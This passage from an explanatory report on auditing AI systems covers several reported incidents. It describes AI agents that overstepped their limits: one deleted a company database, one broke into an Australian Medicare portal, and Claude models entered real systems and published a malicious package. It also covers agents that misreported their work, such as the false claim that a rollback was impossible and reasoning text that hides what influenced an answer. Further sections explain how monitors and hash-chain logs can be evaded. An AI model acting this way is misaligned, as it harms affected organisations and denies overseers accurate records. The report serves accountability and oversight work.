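The second part, about recovery, was wrong. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he then found that the rollback worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as promising that a rollback would reverse "any database changes", which could have given him reason to doubt the agent.

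California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeats the false account even after its correction. It reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups, but also states as fact that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes. A user who believed this might have started rebuilding the database by hand, or overwritten data that was still recoverable.

The public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's copies of the chat, Masad's statements and the successful recovery. The coverage does not include a system log of the commands. It is also a little unclear who recovered the data, since Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin retrieved it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its claim that there were no backups or not known about the recovery options. A log of its tool calls might help to decide between these,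 because it would show whether the agent had looked for backups before making the claim.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes should make a repeat less likely and less damaging, but they would not give users a better record of what the agent had done.

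### Services Australia: when OpenAI knew, and when it told the government

Services Australia, which inherited Robodebt, also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal agent a research question about spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. When it could not get the data it was looking for, it broke into the portal where Services Australia publishes aggregate Medicare figures.

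The best evidence of the timing is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out most of the sequence below, in Australian eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
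| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
| 17 to 19 September | The responsible minister and then the Prime Minister's office learn of the breach |
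| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, citing the Guardian, gives the date the minister heard about the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date the directorate heard. It also puts the breach on 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it on 11 August, each a day earlier than in the tabled documents, probably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI therefore knew for about a month before it told anyone in the Australian government.

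OpenAI said it spent the delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since the company had found the incident in a review of billions of past runs. But on 29 September it apologised and accepted that it should have notified the government sooner, Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

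The delay also affected people whose job was to warn others. On 24 July, the Hugging Face break-in prompted the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) to publish a notice about the risks of AI agents. An agent from the same company had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but Services Australia could not tell the directorate because it didn't know about the entry.

### Three kinds of evidence about the Medicare breach

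The agent's account of its actions is not public. Albanese was interpreting its behaviour, not quoting its reasoning, when he said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

OpenAI's records were detailed enough for its email to list the agent's actions. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The email also reported "no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. That assurance depends on the quality of OpenAI's logs, but the claim about patient records is also supported by the fact that the portal holds no individual medical data.

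Services Australia's own systems did not detect the breach, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency's penetration testers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, helped it confirm that the vulnerability existed. This supports OpenAI's account of how the agent got in, but not its account of how much the agent read.

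The tabled documents record to the minute when OpenAI's email arrived and when staff opened it, but they do not reconstruct what the agent did on the server. In late September, Martin (2026) noted in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

Outsiders tried to work out from public sources what the agent had done. Martin's employer, the security company Recorded Future, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors to a page that needed no login. The agent might therefore have only followed the site's instructions, and the files it wrote might have been ordinary chart images. OpenAI's email, which the ABC obtained, describes something more serious. The archived code was good evidence of how the site worked, but it could not show which route the agent had taken.

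Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to show that agents it linked to OpenAI had probed several sites in May and June, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had initially said the agents' contact with the institute and two state bodies appeared "entirely normal".

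That is hard to reconcile with later disclosures. The tabled documents describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute. OpenAI also acknowledged that agents had found an exposed access key linked to a Victorian health reporting system and had retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey statistics. An unauthorised request made with a valid key can look normal in the receiving system, so the Victorian department may have needed OpenAI's records to recognise what had happened.

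### Anthropic: full transcripts and a changed conclusion

Anthropic had much fuller records of the incidents involving its Claude models. Its researchers had run cybersecurity tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which models had entered real systems.

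Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and then stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after trying and failing to abort its task.

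The transcripts contain the reasoning text each model wrote before acting, every action it took and the result of each, so the order of events is fairly clear. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action, had committed to the upload by its 70th and published the package around its 1,400th.

What the models believed is much less certain. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 had believed the repository was part of the simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The evidence was Mythos 5's repeated written statements that its surroundings were simulated. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this conclusion and conceded that it should not have relied solely on the model's stated beliefs.

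In further experiments, researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning text in the original run had clearly acknowledged such signs only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a line in the results stated outright that the server was real.

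Anthropic now describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as biased and its conduct as reckless, but it found no attempt to conceal evidence. It remains unsure whether the model's statements matched its internal state, because the tools for reading that state gave only weak hints and can produce false explanations. Questioning the model did not resolve this uncertainty either. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of answers ordinarily and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note.

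In July, Anthropic had treated the internal research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. But when the researchers replayed that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Because a transcript records only one outcome, a reader can easily mistake a lucky result for the model's usual behavior.

Reasoning text can also hinder a review. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about half without the reasoning text. A human reviewer might benefit from reading the list of actions before the explanations.

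There is little independent evidence. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so the discovery depended entirely on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic infers that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies that test new software in isolation. If so, that would limit the harm. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

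The relevant transcripts were hard to find. The first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed some that had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR. They included the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which had been on record for about seven months without anyone noticing it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

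### Logs that nobody kept

Many organisations have less to work with than Anthropic did. Brandy Wityak, who handles complex incidents at the security company LevelBlue, says in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* that clients often misjudge what they record. Some take three days to report that they cannot find a log or never stored it, and others wrongly believed they were logging certain events. Wityak gave no figures and was discussing employees' unapproved use of AI tools, but an investigation of an agent would often depend on the same logs.

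Logs may be gone by the time investigators arrive, because many systems overwrite their oldest entries. Wityak expects firewall records of connections to AI companies to disappear first, although they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the organisation and when. Data held only in a computer's memory is even easier to lose, since anything the user does next may overwrite it. Responders therefore try to secure the user's device and stop systems from overwriting their logs before analysing anything.

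A log can also be incomplete even when it is switched on. In 2025, the audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant did not include some of its activity. Hash chains and other techniques that reveal tampering cannot restore an entry the system never wrote.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations that use AI agents to log the agents' activity comprehensively and require human approval for high-impact actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. An organisation whose systems are entered by an outside agent cannot control those approvals. It can only keep its own logs long enough to still have them when it learns of the breach. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for a hypothetical 60 days, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 18 August. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so a prompt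 warning would have left several days to save the entries. By the time the email arrived in September, they would have been gone for three weeks.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents would reduce this risk. The Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider one after an urgent review of the Medicare breach, according to *Австралія розгляне обов'язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, UA.News' summary of the Guardian's coverage.

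## Models' written reasoning: whether it records how an answer was reached

Many language models now write out a series of steps before they answer. Anthropic could put the Claude incidents in order partly because it had kept this reasoning text, but it also drew a wrong conclusion from the text about what a model had believed. The text is still attractive to anyone assembling an audit trail because it is written as the model works, nobody has to type it, and it gives reasons in ordinary language, which an event log does not.

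Suppose the tool that summarised the warehouse worker's file had written: "The employer confirms a seated post. Nothing in the medical evidence rules out seated work. Recommend refusal." A reviewer might well file this as the record of the reasoning behind the refusal, which would be right only if the text is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer.

### What faithfulness requires

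A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It computes each token from all the text before it, including the instructions, the documents and what it has already written, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But the model can also use information from the documents without mentioning it in the reasoning, and the computation that selects each token does not appear in the text.

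*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. Faithful steps must have affected the answer and must mention anything else that did. The refusal text could fail either condition. The model might have recommended refusal whatever it wrote about the employer, or the missed appointment, which the text does not mention, might have counted against the claimant.

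Researchers can test whether the written steps affect a model's answer by changing them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt a step, the model probably did not depend on that step. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a buyer cannot apply one score for a model to every use.

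### Explanations on request, and summaries

After signing, the caseworker could ask the tool why it had recommended refusal. The reply might look like reasoning text, but the model would be writing it after the answer. The model has no memory of its earlier computation, so it composes an account that fits the earlier conversation, which sometimes no longer includes the reasoning text. That account may be correct, or as wrong as the Replit agent's statement about rollbacks. The way someone asks can also change the account, as it did when Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5. An auditor should record when someone asked for such an explanation, and keep the explanation separate from anything the model wrote during the work.

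Many products do not show the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what vendors documented in May 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models returned a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the text. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, returned nothing by default.

A summary of the reasoning can omit material. If the model dismissed the surgeon's letter in half a sentence, the summary might not mention the letter, and the agency would have no full text to compare it with. The agency has to choose its settings before the work starts. If it learns only when a claimant appeals that the default leaves out the reasoning text, it will have none for the earlier decisions unless the vendor kept a copy and agrees to release it.

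### The hint experiment

An influence that the reasoning text leaves out is hard to detect unless the reader already knows about it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers therefore planted one. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If the model switched to A, the hint was very probably the cause, since nothing else in the question had changed. They then checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint.

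The models' written reasoning usually did not mention the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some hints were messages saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which is the kind of influence an auditor would most want to know about. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time, and R1 19%.

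In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their written reasoning disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Often they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead, so a reviewer who read only that argument would have seen a made-up reason for the choice.

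These models are from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The researchers counted only cases where a short hint had changed the answer, so the results do not show that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. There is also an objection to the scoring. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

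The objection matters less to an auditor than to a researcher. If the missed appointment made the model read the medical evidence more harshly, the text might be faithful by some other measure, but it would still not show the claimant that the appointment had counted against her.

An auditor can conclude little from a factor's absence from a model's written reasoning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the missed appointment influenced the recommendation, and that the written reasoning includes such influences 25% of the time and never includes factors that had no effect. If the appointment isn't mentioned, the chance that it had an influence falls only to about 16%. If the reasoning included influences 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%. The auditor seldom knows which of these rates applies to the model.

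*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found the same problem in ordinary benchmark questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports each with a different argument. Models that reason before answering did better than others, but their written reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

### Training pressure, and models that need the text less

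Training can unintentionally make a model's reasoning text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning text was no longer visible, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

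The 61% comes from counting words, so it probably overstates how much disclosure fell. At the end of the run, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, while the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Google describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Still, a benefits agency could easily repeat the mistake by asking its vendor to penalise reasoning text that refers to a claimant's accent or postcode. The resulting tool might go on using these details without mentioning them.

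OpenAI has studied causes of unreliable reasoning text that have less to do with penalties. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and to change their reasoning text on instruction. Both abilities should make the text less reliable. The researchers found that the first improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. As models become more intelligent, the researchers expect their reasoning text to become a poorer guide to how they reached an answer.

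They call both abilities imperfect proxies, which seems right. A model that could do a task without writing out the steps may write them out anyway, and one that could disguise its reasoning may have no reason to. But the ability to disguise reasoning has grown fast. In one test, GPT-6 Astra altered its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* in the Financial Express. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

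An agency may not notice any of this. When its vendor replaces the model, the logs will have the same fields as before and the reasoning text will probably read just as well.

### When reasoning text is still good evidence

Many researchers who study these failures still want organisations to keep and read models' written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described monitoring this reasoning as imperfect but promising and recommended combining it with other safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the same position in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

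In experiments for *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that a monitor that reads reasoning text outperforms one that sees only actions in practical settings, and that longer reasoning is typically more informative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without the reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

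A later test had the opposite result. As Exame reports, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of simulated security tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness when it read Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. The published account of the British test does not give the number of records or explain the result. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a reviewer from another company might have done better.

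How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted depends largely on the task. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a replication, on eleven models, of an earlier finding by Emmons and others. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones. When a hint was useful only after some computation, they had to write the computation out, and the hint appeared in the text. Google's latest model seems similarly constrained. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads its safety report as showing that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, but that it performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

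Reasoning text is therefore most useful where the model needs it to get the answer. If a tool has to turn a year of irregular payslips into 26 fortnightly figures and compare each with what the claimant reported, it will probably have to write down intermediate results. A reviewer can redo the sums and find the first wrong one. But a model can decide in a single step that a person with a back injury can do seated work, and it could write almost anything beforehand. Unfortunately, many disputed decisions depend on short judgements like this one. Tasks that need written working in one model may also not need it in the next, as the results from Wang and colleagues imply.

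Even unfaithful written reasoning can help a reviewer catch a mistake. The invented tool wrote that nothing in the medical evidence ruled out seated work, but the surgeon's letter on page 41 of the file shows that this is false. The reviewer can see that the agency should reopen the case without knowing whether the false claim led to the recommendation.

### Replaying the decision

A reviewer can run the model again and observe what it does, rather than rely on what it wrote about its reasons. Auditors check human procedures in a similar way, called re-performance. This works only if the agency saved enough at the time to repeat the original run.

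| What to save | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including the standing instructions and the text taken from each document | If page 41 was a poor scan, the software may have passed on a blank page, and the model never had the letter |
| Documents and search results the tool retrieved, as they stood that day | The database or search index may have changed since |
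| The exact model version | A general product name may refer to a different model a month later |
| Settings, such as randomness, reasoning effort and length limits | A short length limit, for example, can cut material from a summary |
| The original output | The reviewer needs something to compare the replay with |

When the model acts as an agent, the agency also has to save the reply to each tool call. A reviewer can then feed the saved replies back to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, without merging the claims records a second time.

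The replay may still produce different words, or a different recommendation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Lowering a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even then the output can change, because computers round numbers as they calculate. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can depend on which other customers' requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. Some vendors let customers fix the random draw with a number called a seed, but this does not guarantee identical output on their servers. Some reasoning models also do not let customers set the temperature.

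A single replay therefore proves little, and the reviewer should run many. If the summary leaves out the surgeon's letter in 70 of 100 replays, the tool has a systematic fault and other claimants are probably affected. If it leaves out the letter in only two, the original omission may have been chance, or the saved inputs may differ from what the model received. The Anthropic research model that stopped its attack did so in 5.5% of replays, and a reviewer would need 53 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing behavior that rare at least once.

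Replays can also test a suspected influence. The reviewer deletes the missed appointment from the file, runs the tool another 100 times and compares the results. If refusals fall from 90 in 100 to 40, the appointment mattered, whatever the reasoning text said. This is the hint experiment in reverse, carried out on the agency's own case. It shows how the model tends to treat such a file, but not what happened in the original run. The reasoning text from a replay can't replace the lost original either, because the model writes new text each time.

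All of this works only if the model still exists. Most agencies use a model that runs on the vendor's servers, and they never have a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. When the vendor retires the model, requests to it fail or go to a successor. The vendor may keep the old weights, but an outside reviewer cannot run them without its cooperation. Running the successor on the saved file tests a different system. If the successor mentions the surgeon's letter, that doesn't show whether the old model tended to omit it. The warehouse worker appealed after eight months, when the model might still have been available, but investigators were still questioning people about Robodebt a decade after the decisions they were examining.

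Vendors usually announce retirements in advance, so an agency could replay a sample of its most serious decisions before the model is retired and save the results. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and keep the weights and the software that ran them. The agency would then give up the strongest models and have to maintain old software for as long as claimants can appeal. Both options require keeping the medical file in the form the model received it, and any extra copy creates privacy risks.

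### What an auditor can infer

If the system automatically saved the full reasoning text, an auditor can treat it as good evidence of what the model wrote before answering. How much more the auditor can learn from it depends on the question.

| Question | What the reasoning text can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did a document reach the model? | Strong evidence if the text quotes a detail found only there; silence shows little | The saved inputs |
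| Is the calculation correct? | Often enough to find the wrong step | The source figures |
| Did the stated reason produce the answer? | Some evidence for long working, little for a short judgement | Replays with the relevant fact changed |
| Did an unmentioned factor play no part? | Very little | Replays without that factor |
| What did an agent change? | Its plan, at best | Tool calls and the records of the affected system |
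| Did the caseworker rely on the text? | Nothing | The decision record |

An auditor should usually give more weight to written reasoning that suggests an improper motive than to reasoning that looks innocent. Training can teach a model to stop mentioning a shortcut, as in Google's run, and there is no obvious pressure on it to invent an improper motive. But models also raise possibilities and then reject them, so one sentence about a claimant's postcode does not prove that the postcode affected the answer. The auditor can test whether it did by changing the postcode in the replays.

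The auditor would also like to know how informative a particular model's written reasoning is, but vendors disclose only part of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish four indicators, covering the text's naturalness, its faithfulness, how well monitoring detects problems, and how much the text adds. The paper reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one. An agency can ask for the missing figures before it signs a contract, and should ask again whenever the vendor changes the model.

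## A tamper-evident audit trail: how the design works and what it cannot prove

A reviewer who wants to replay a decision or find out who approved a tool needs records that are in one place and that nobody has secretly changed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological log of technical events and human approvals, which are often scattered across several systems. The log would also be tamper-evident, meaning that a reviewer could detect later changes.

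### From training data to incident reports

The log follows a model through five stages.

| Stage | What the trail should hold |
|---|---|
| Building the underlying model | Sources and licences of the training data, training settings, test results, the decision to release |
| Choosing a model | Exact version, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, who is responsible |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of the data, prompts and safety rules; test results and known limits; who judged it ready |
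| Deployment | When and where it went live, its settings, which users it covers, who can change it |
| Operation | Use, recurring checks, incidents and what staff did about them |

Software writes most of the entries, under labels such as "Evaluation", "DeploymentCompleted" and "ServingConfigChanged". People write the other three types. An approval authorises a step such as releasing a new version. A risk waiver allows a departure from a normal control, within limits of time or scope. An attestation states that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reason, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

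Every entry has the same basic fields: its own number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and two hashes (explained below). A digital signature is optional. The shared identifiers link technical events to human decisions. Suppose a waiver lets version 2.1 of the benefits agency's summariser run until 30 June without tests on scanned letters. A reviewer who searches for that version and finds it still running in July can see that the agency has exceeded the waiver. A regulator or industry body could also add rules, such as requiring approval before every deployment.

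Emitters, small pieces of code attached to software the organisation already runs, write entries to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no edits. A reviewer can use an auditor interface to check the hashes, put together the timeline of one deployment, compare two versions and export an extract. A vendor that won't share its training records can publish a signed reference to them, which its customers can cite in their own trails.

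In the warehouse worker's case, this trail would show which version of the summariser was live that day, what its settings were and who had authorised them. If someone had halved the length of the summaries a week earlier, that might explain why the surgeon's letter was missing. But the design mostly records the system, not each document it produces. The proposed record for an individual request consists of hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs kept elsewhere. The reviewer would still need the retained draft and the caseworker's decision record.

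### What the researchers built

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library. It includes emitters for a common model-training tool and a common web framework, and a command-line form for approvals, waivers and attestations. The library writes the entries to a text file, and a checking program reports the first hash that doesn't match. The library comes with a short illustrative log produced by the example code.

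This shows that the parts fit together. The paper describes the overhead as modest but gives no timings. It also reports no tampering tests, trials with auditors or use in a live organisation. Its two example incidents, involving a mortgage chatbot and a medical scribe, are invented. The researchers leave open whether anyone would use such a trail and whether it would change how people behave.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

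A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in this library, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a sixty-page file. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma will almost certainly give a different one. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or two messages with the same hash. A forger therefore can't feasibly reword an altered record so that it produces the old hash.

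Storing a separate hash beside each record would achieve little, because the forger could replace both. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

**h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)**

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous entry's hash, and || means joining the two. The first entry uses a fixed starting word in place of a previous hash. The technique is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a similar system for AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

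Suppose the agency's log has four entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 2.1 missed key evidence in 6 of 100 test files | START | 3f8a |
| 2 | R. Osei approves version 2.1 for disability claims | 3f8a | b21c |
| 3 | Version 2.1 goes live | b21c | 77e0 |
| 4 | Length limit for summaries cut from 800 words to 400 | 77e0 | c95d |

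After a series of wrongful refusals, Osei changes the approver in entry 2 to L. Brandt, who has since left the agency. The checking program joins 3f8a to the altered record, calculates the hash and gets 0d46. The stored hash is b21c, so the program reports a mismatch at entry 2.

Osei could replace b21c with 0d46. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would still give b21c as the previous hash, so the mismatch would move there. Correcting entry 3 would change its hash and move the mismatch to entry 4. A reviewer who finds a mismatch learns that someone changed the log and roughly where. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as a backup, to find out who did it or what the original name was.

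### Why someone else has to hold a hash

If Osei also corrects entry 4, all four entries pass. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can do this. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured a similar library at 38.9 microseconds per entry for a log of 100,000 entries, so an insider could rebuild a log of that size in about four seconds.

The rewritten log's last hash is no longer c95d. If the agency had emailed c95d to an outside auditor on the day of entry 4, the auditor could recalculate the chain and see that it now ends in a different hash. Keeping a recent hash elsewhere is called anchoring, and one short string is enough to protect every entry before it. Whoever holds the hash must be outside the insider's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an organisation that keeps an append-only log on its own systems is still asking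 outsiders to trust it.

The auditor should also keep the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on software that screens AI-assisted genetic design, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If Osei deletes entry 4, the other three still pass every check. Ojewale and colleagues claim that replaying the chain would confirm that nobody had cut the log short, but a chain alone cannot confirm this. They mention outside time-stamping as an option, but the library they describe does not include it.

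Anchoring cannot protect entries that someone changes before the next hash goes out. If Osei alters a morning entry at four in the afternoon and the agency sends its hash at midnight, the auditor receives the hash of the altered version. The method in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) has a similar limit, since it protects only entries made before an attacker takes over the machine.

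### Measured costs and tampering tests

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with anchoring on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They and Nakrani both report measurements.

| | AuditWeave | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per entry | 22.4 microseconds, against 0.24 for adding it to a list in memory | 47.6 microseconds, against 20.3 for plain logging |
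| Storage per entry | Not reported | 512 bytes, against 272 |
| Tampering detected by the chain alone | All 2,000 random changes | 90% of edits and deletions, all reorderings, no forked histories |
| Tampering detected with anchoring | Not tested | All of it |

The two designs have different baselines, so their overheads are not comparable, but both are tiny compared with the time a language model takes to answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their design adds 48 microseconds per entry, but that is the total time, and the increase over plain logging is about 27 microseconds. For a million entries, this comes to 27 seconds of computing and 240 megabytes of storage. The workloads were mostly synthetic, though a small check on real traces from a coding agent showed the same pattern.

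The chain in Agent Flight Recorder scored 90% because it missed changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. No plain chain can reveal that someone removed its last entry, so Nakrani's trials, which had a perfect score, presumably left that case out. They also left out an insider who repairs the hashes, and Nakrani acknowledges that such an insider would defeat the design. The perfect score shows only that the code works as intended, though a buyer may think it shows more.

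A forked history is a pair of logs that agree up to some point and then differ. Osei could show the auditor one version and a court another, and each would pass verification on its own. Only anchoring detected these forks.

Anchoring after every 100 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most organisations don't need either, and the researchers recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between parties that have not agreed on a neutral third party. A benefits agency could instead send its hash to the national auditor every hour for almost nothing.

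### Events that never reached the log

Events left out of a chain are harder to notice than a log that nobody switched on, because the chain still looks complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check of the log alone can detect such omissions. Suppose an agent sends two emails with approval and logs both. If it also sends a third without approval and without logging it, the log is still identical, down to the last hash, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases. Signatures and anchoring don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist.

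Omissions like this happen without dishonesty. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked again, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

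The remedy comes from accounting, where auditors test for occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether every event was recorded). Both tests require a second record that someone else keeps.

For the benefits agency, that could be the bill for its AI model. Suppose the supplier bills 1,000 calls for March and the agency's log holds 987. The totals differ by 13, but the agency should match individual calls. It asks the supplier for a list with request numbers and finds that 981 calls are in both records, 19 are only on the bill and six are only in the log.

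| Unmatched calls | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Billed, not logged | 8 | The software retried after a timeout, and the emitter logged only the first attempt |
| Billed, not logged | 5 | Made late on the last day of February, which was already March on the supplier's clock |
| Billed, not logged | 4 | An engineer tested the tool from a laptop, bypassing the emitter |
| Billed, not logged | 2 | None found |
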